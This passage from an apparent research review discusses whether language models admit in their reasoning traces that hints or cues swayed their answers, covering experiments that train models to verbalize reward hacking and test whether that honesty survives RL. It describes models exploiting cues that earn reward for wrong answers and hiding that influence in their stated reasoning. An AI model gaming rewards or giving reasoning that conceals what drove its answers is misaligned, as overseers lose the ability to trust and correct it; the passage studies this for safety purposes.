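Some of the measures are lenient. On the arithmetic problems, a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number. When the model follows the hint, that number is also its answer, so a trace that only states the answer would pass. The stable rate of explicit admissions on the mathematics problems is more convincing, especially because the training there contained no hints. These training experiments used ordinary instruction-tuned models, so it is unknown whether the method would help a student that had already learned to reason from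 a teacher.

### Does a habit taught before RL survive?

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to admit when a cue had influenced it, training it on traces that a language model had rewritten to mention cues the originals hid. They then trained the model with RL, using new kinds of cue, absent from the fine-tuning, to mark which wrong answers would earn a high reward. The model could earn that reward by following the cues, whether or not it admitted doing so.

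*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), a summary published by Scale AI, reports that the fine-tuning raised the rate at which the model admitted its shortcuts from 11 to 94 per cent. The higher figure was measured after RL, so RL can't have lowered the rate by more than a few points.

This fits the way GRPO assigns credit. A reward that doesn't depend on the reasoning neither favours nor penalises honest traces. If a model already writes "the professor chose A, so I will too" before a rewarded answer, RL reinforces that sentence along with the answer. A false rationale learned from a teacher could survive for the same reason. A warm-up may affect a student's reasoning for longer than it affects the labels, as the rulebook experiments also suggested.

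The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary rationale distillation. Turpin and colleagues inserted the cue themselves, so they knew what had influenced the model, and the rewritten traces could name the true cause. A teacher that explains the neighbours post has no information about what the student relies on. To copy the method, a developer could add a note to some posts, such as "another moderator found this harmless", and record which labels change. The student would then train on traces that mention the note only when it changed the label. It may not also learn to mention its reliance on "you-know-where", because honesty about one kind of cue transferred poorly to another in Hase and Potts's experiments.

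Hase and Potts later tried the same fine-tuning as a baseline, and it raised the G-mean by 5 points, compared with 27 for their own method. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because the G-mean also counts false confessions, while Turpin and colleagues' rewriting targeted only influences that traces had hidden. The comparison raises doubts about how well the fine-tuning teaches models to disclose influences, but it doesn't test whether they keep doing so, because it didn't include a later round of RL that rewarded exploiting cues.
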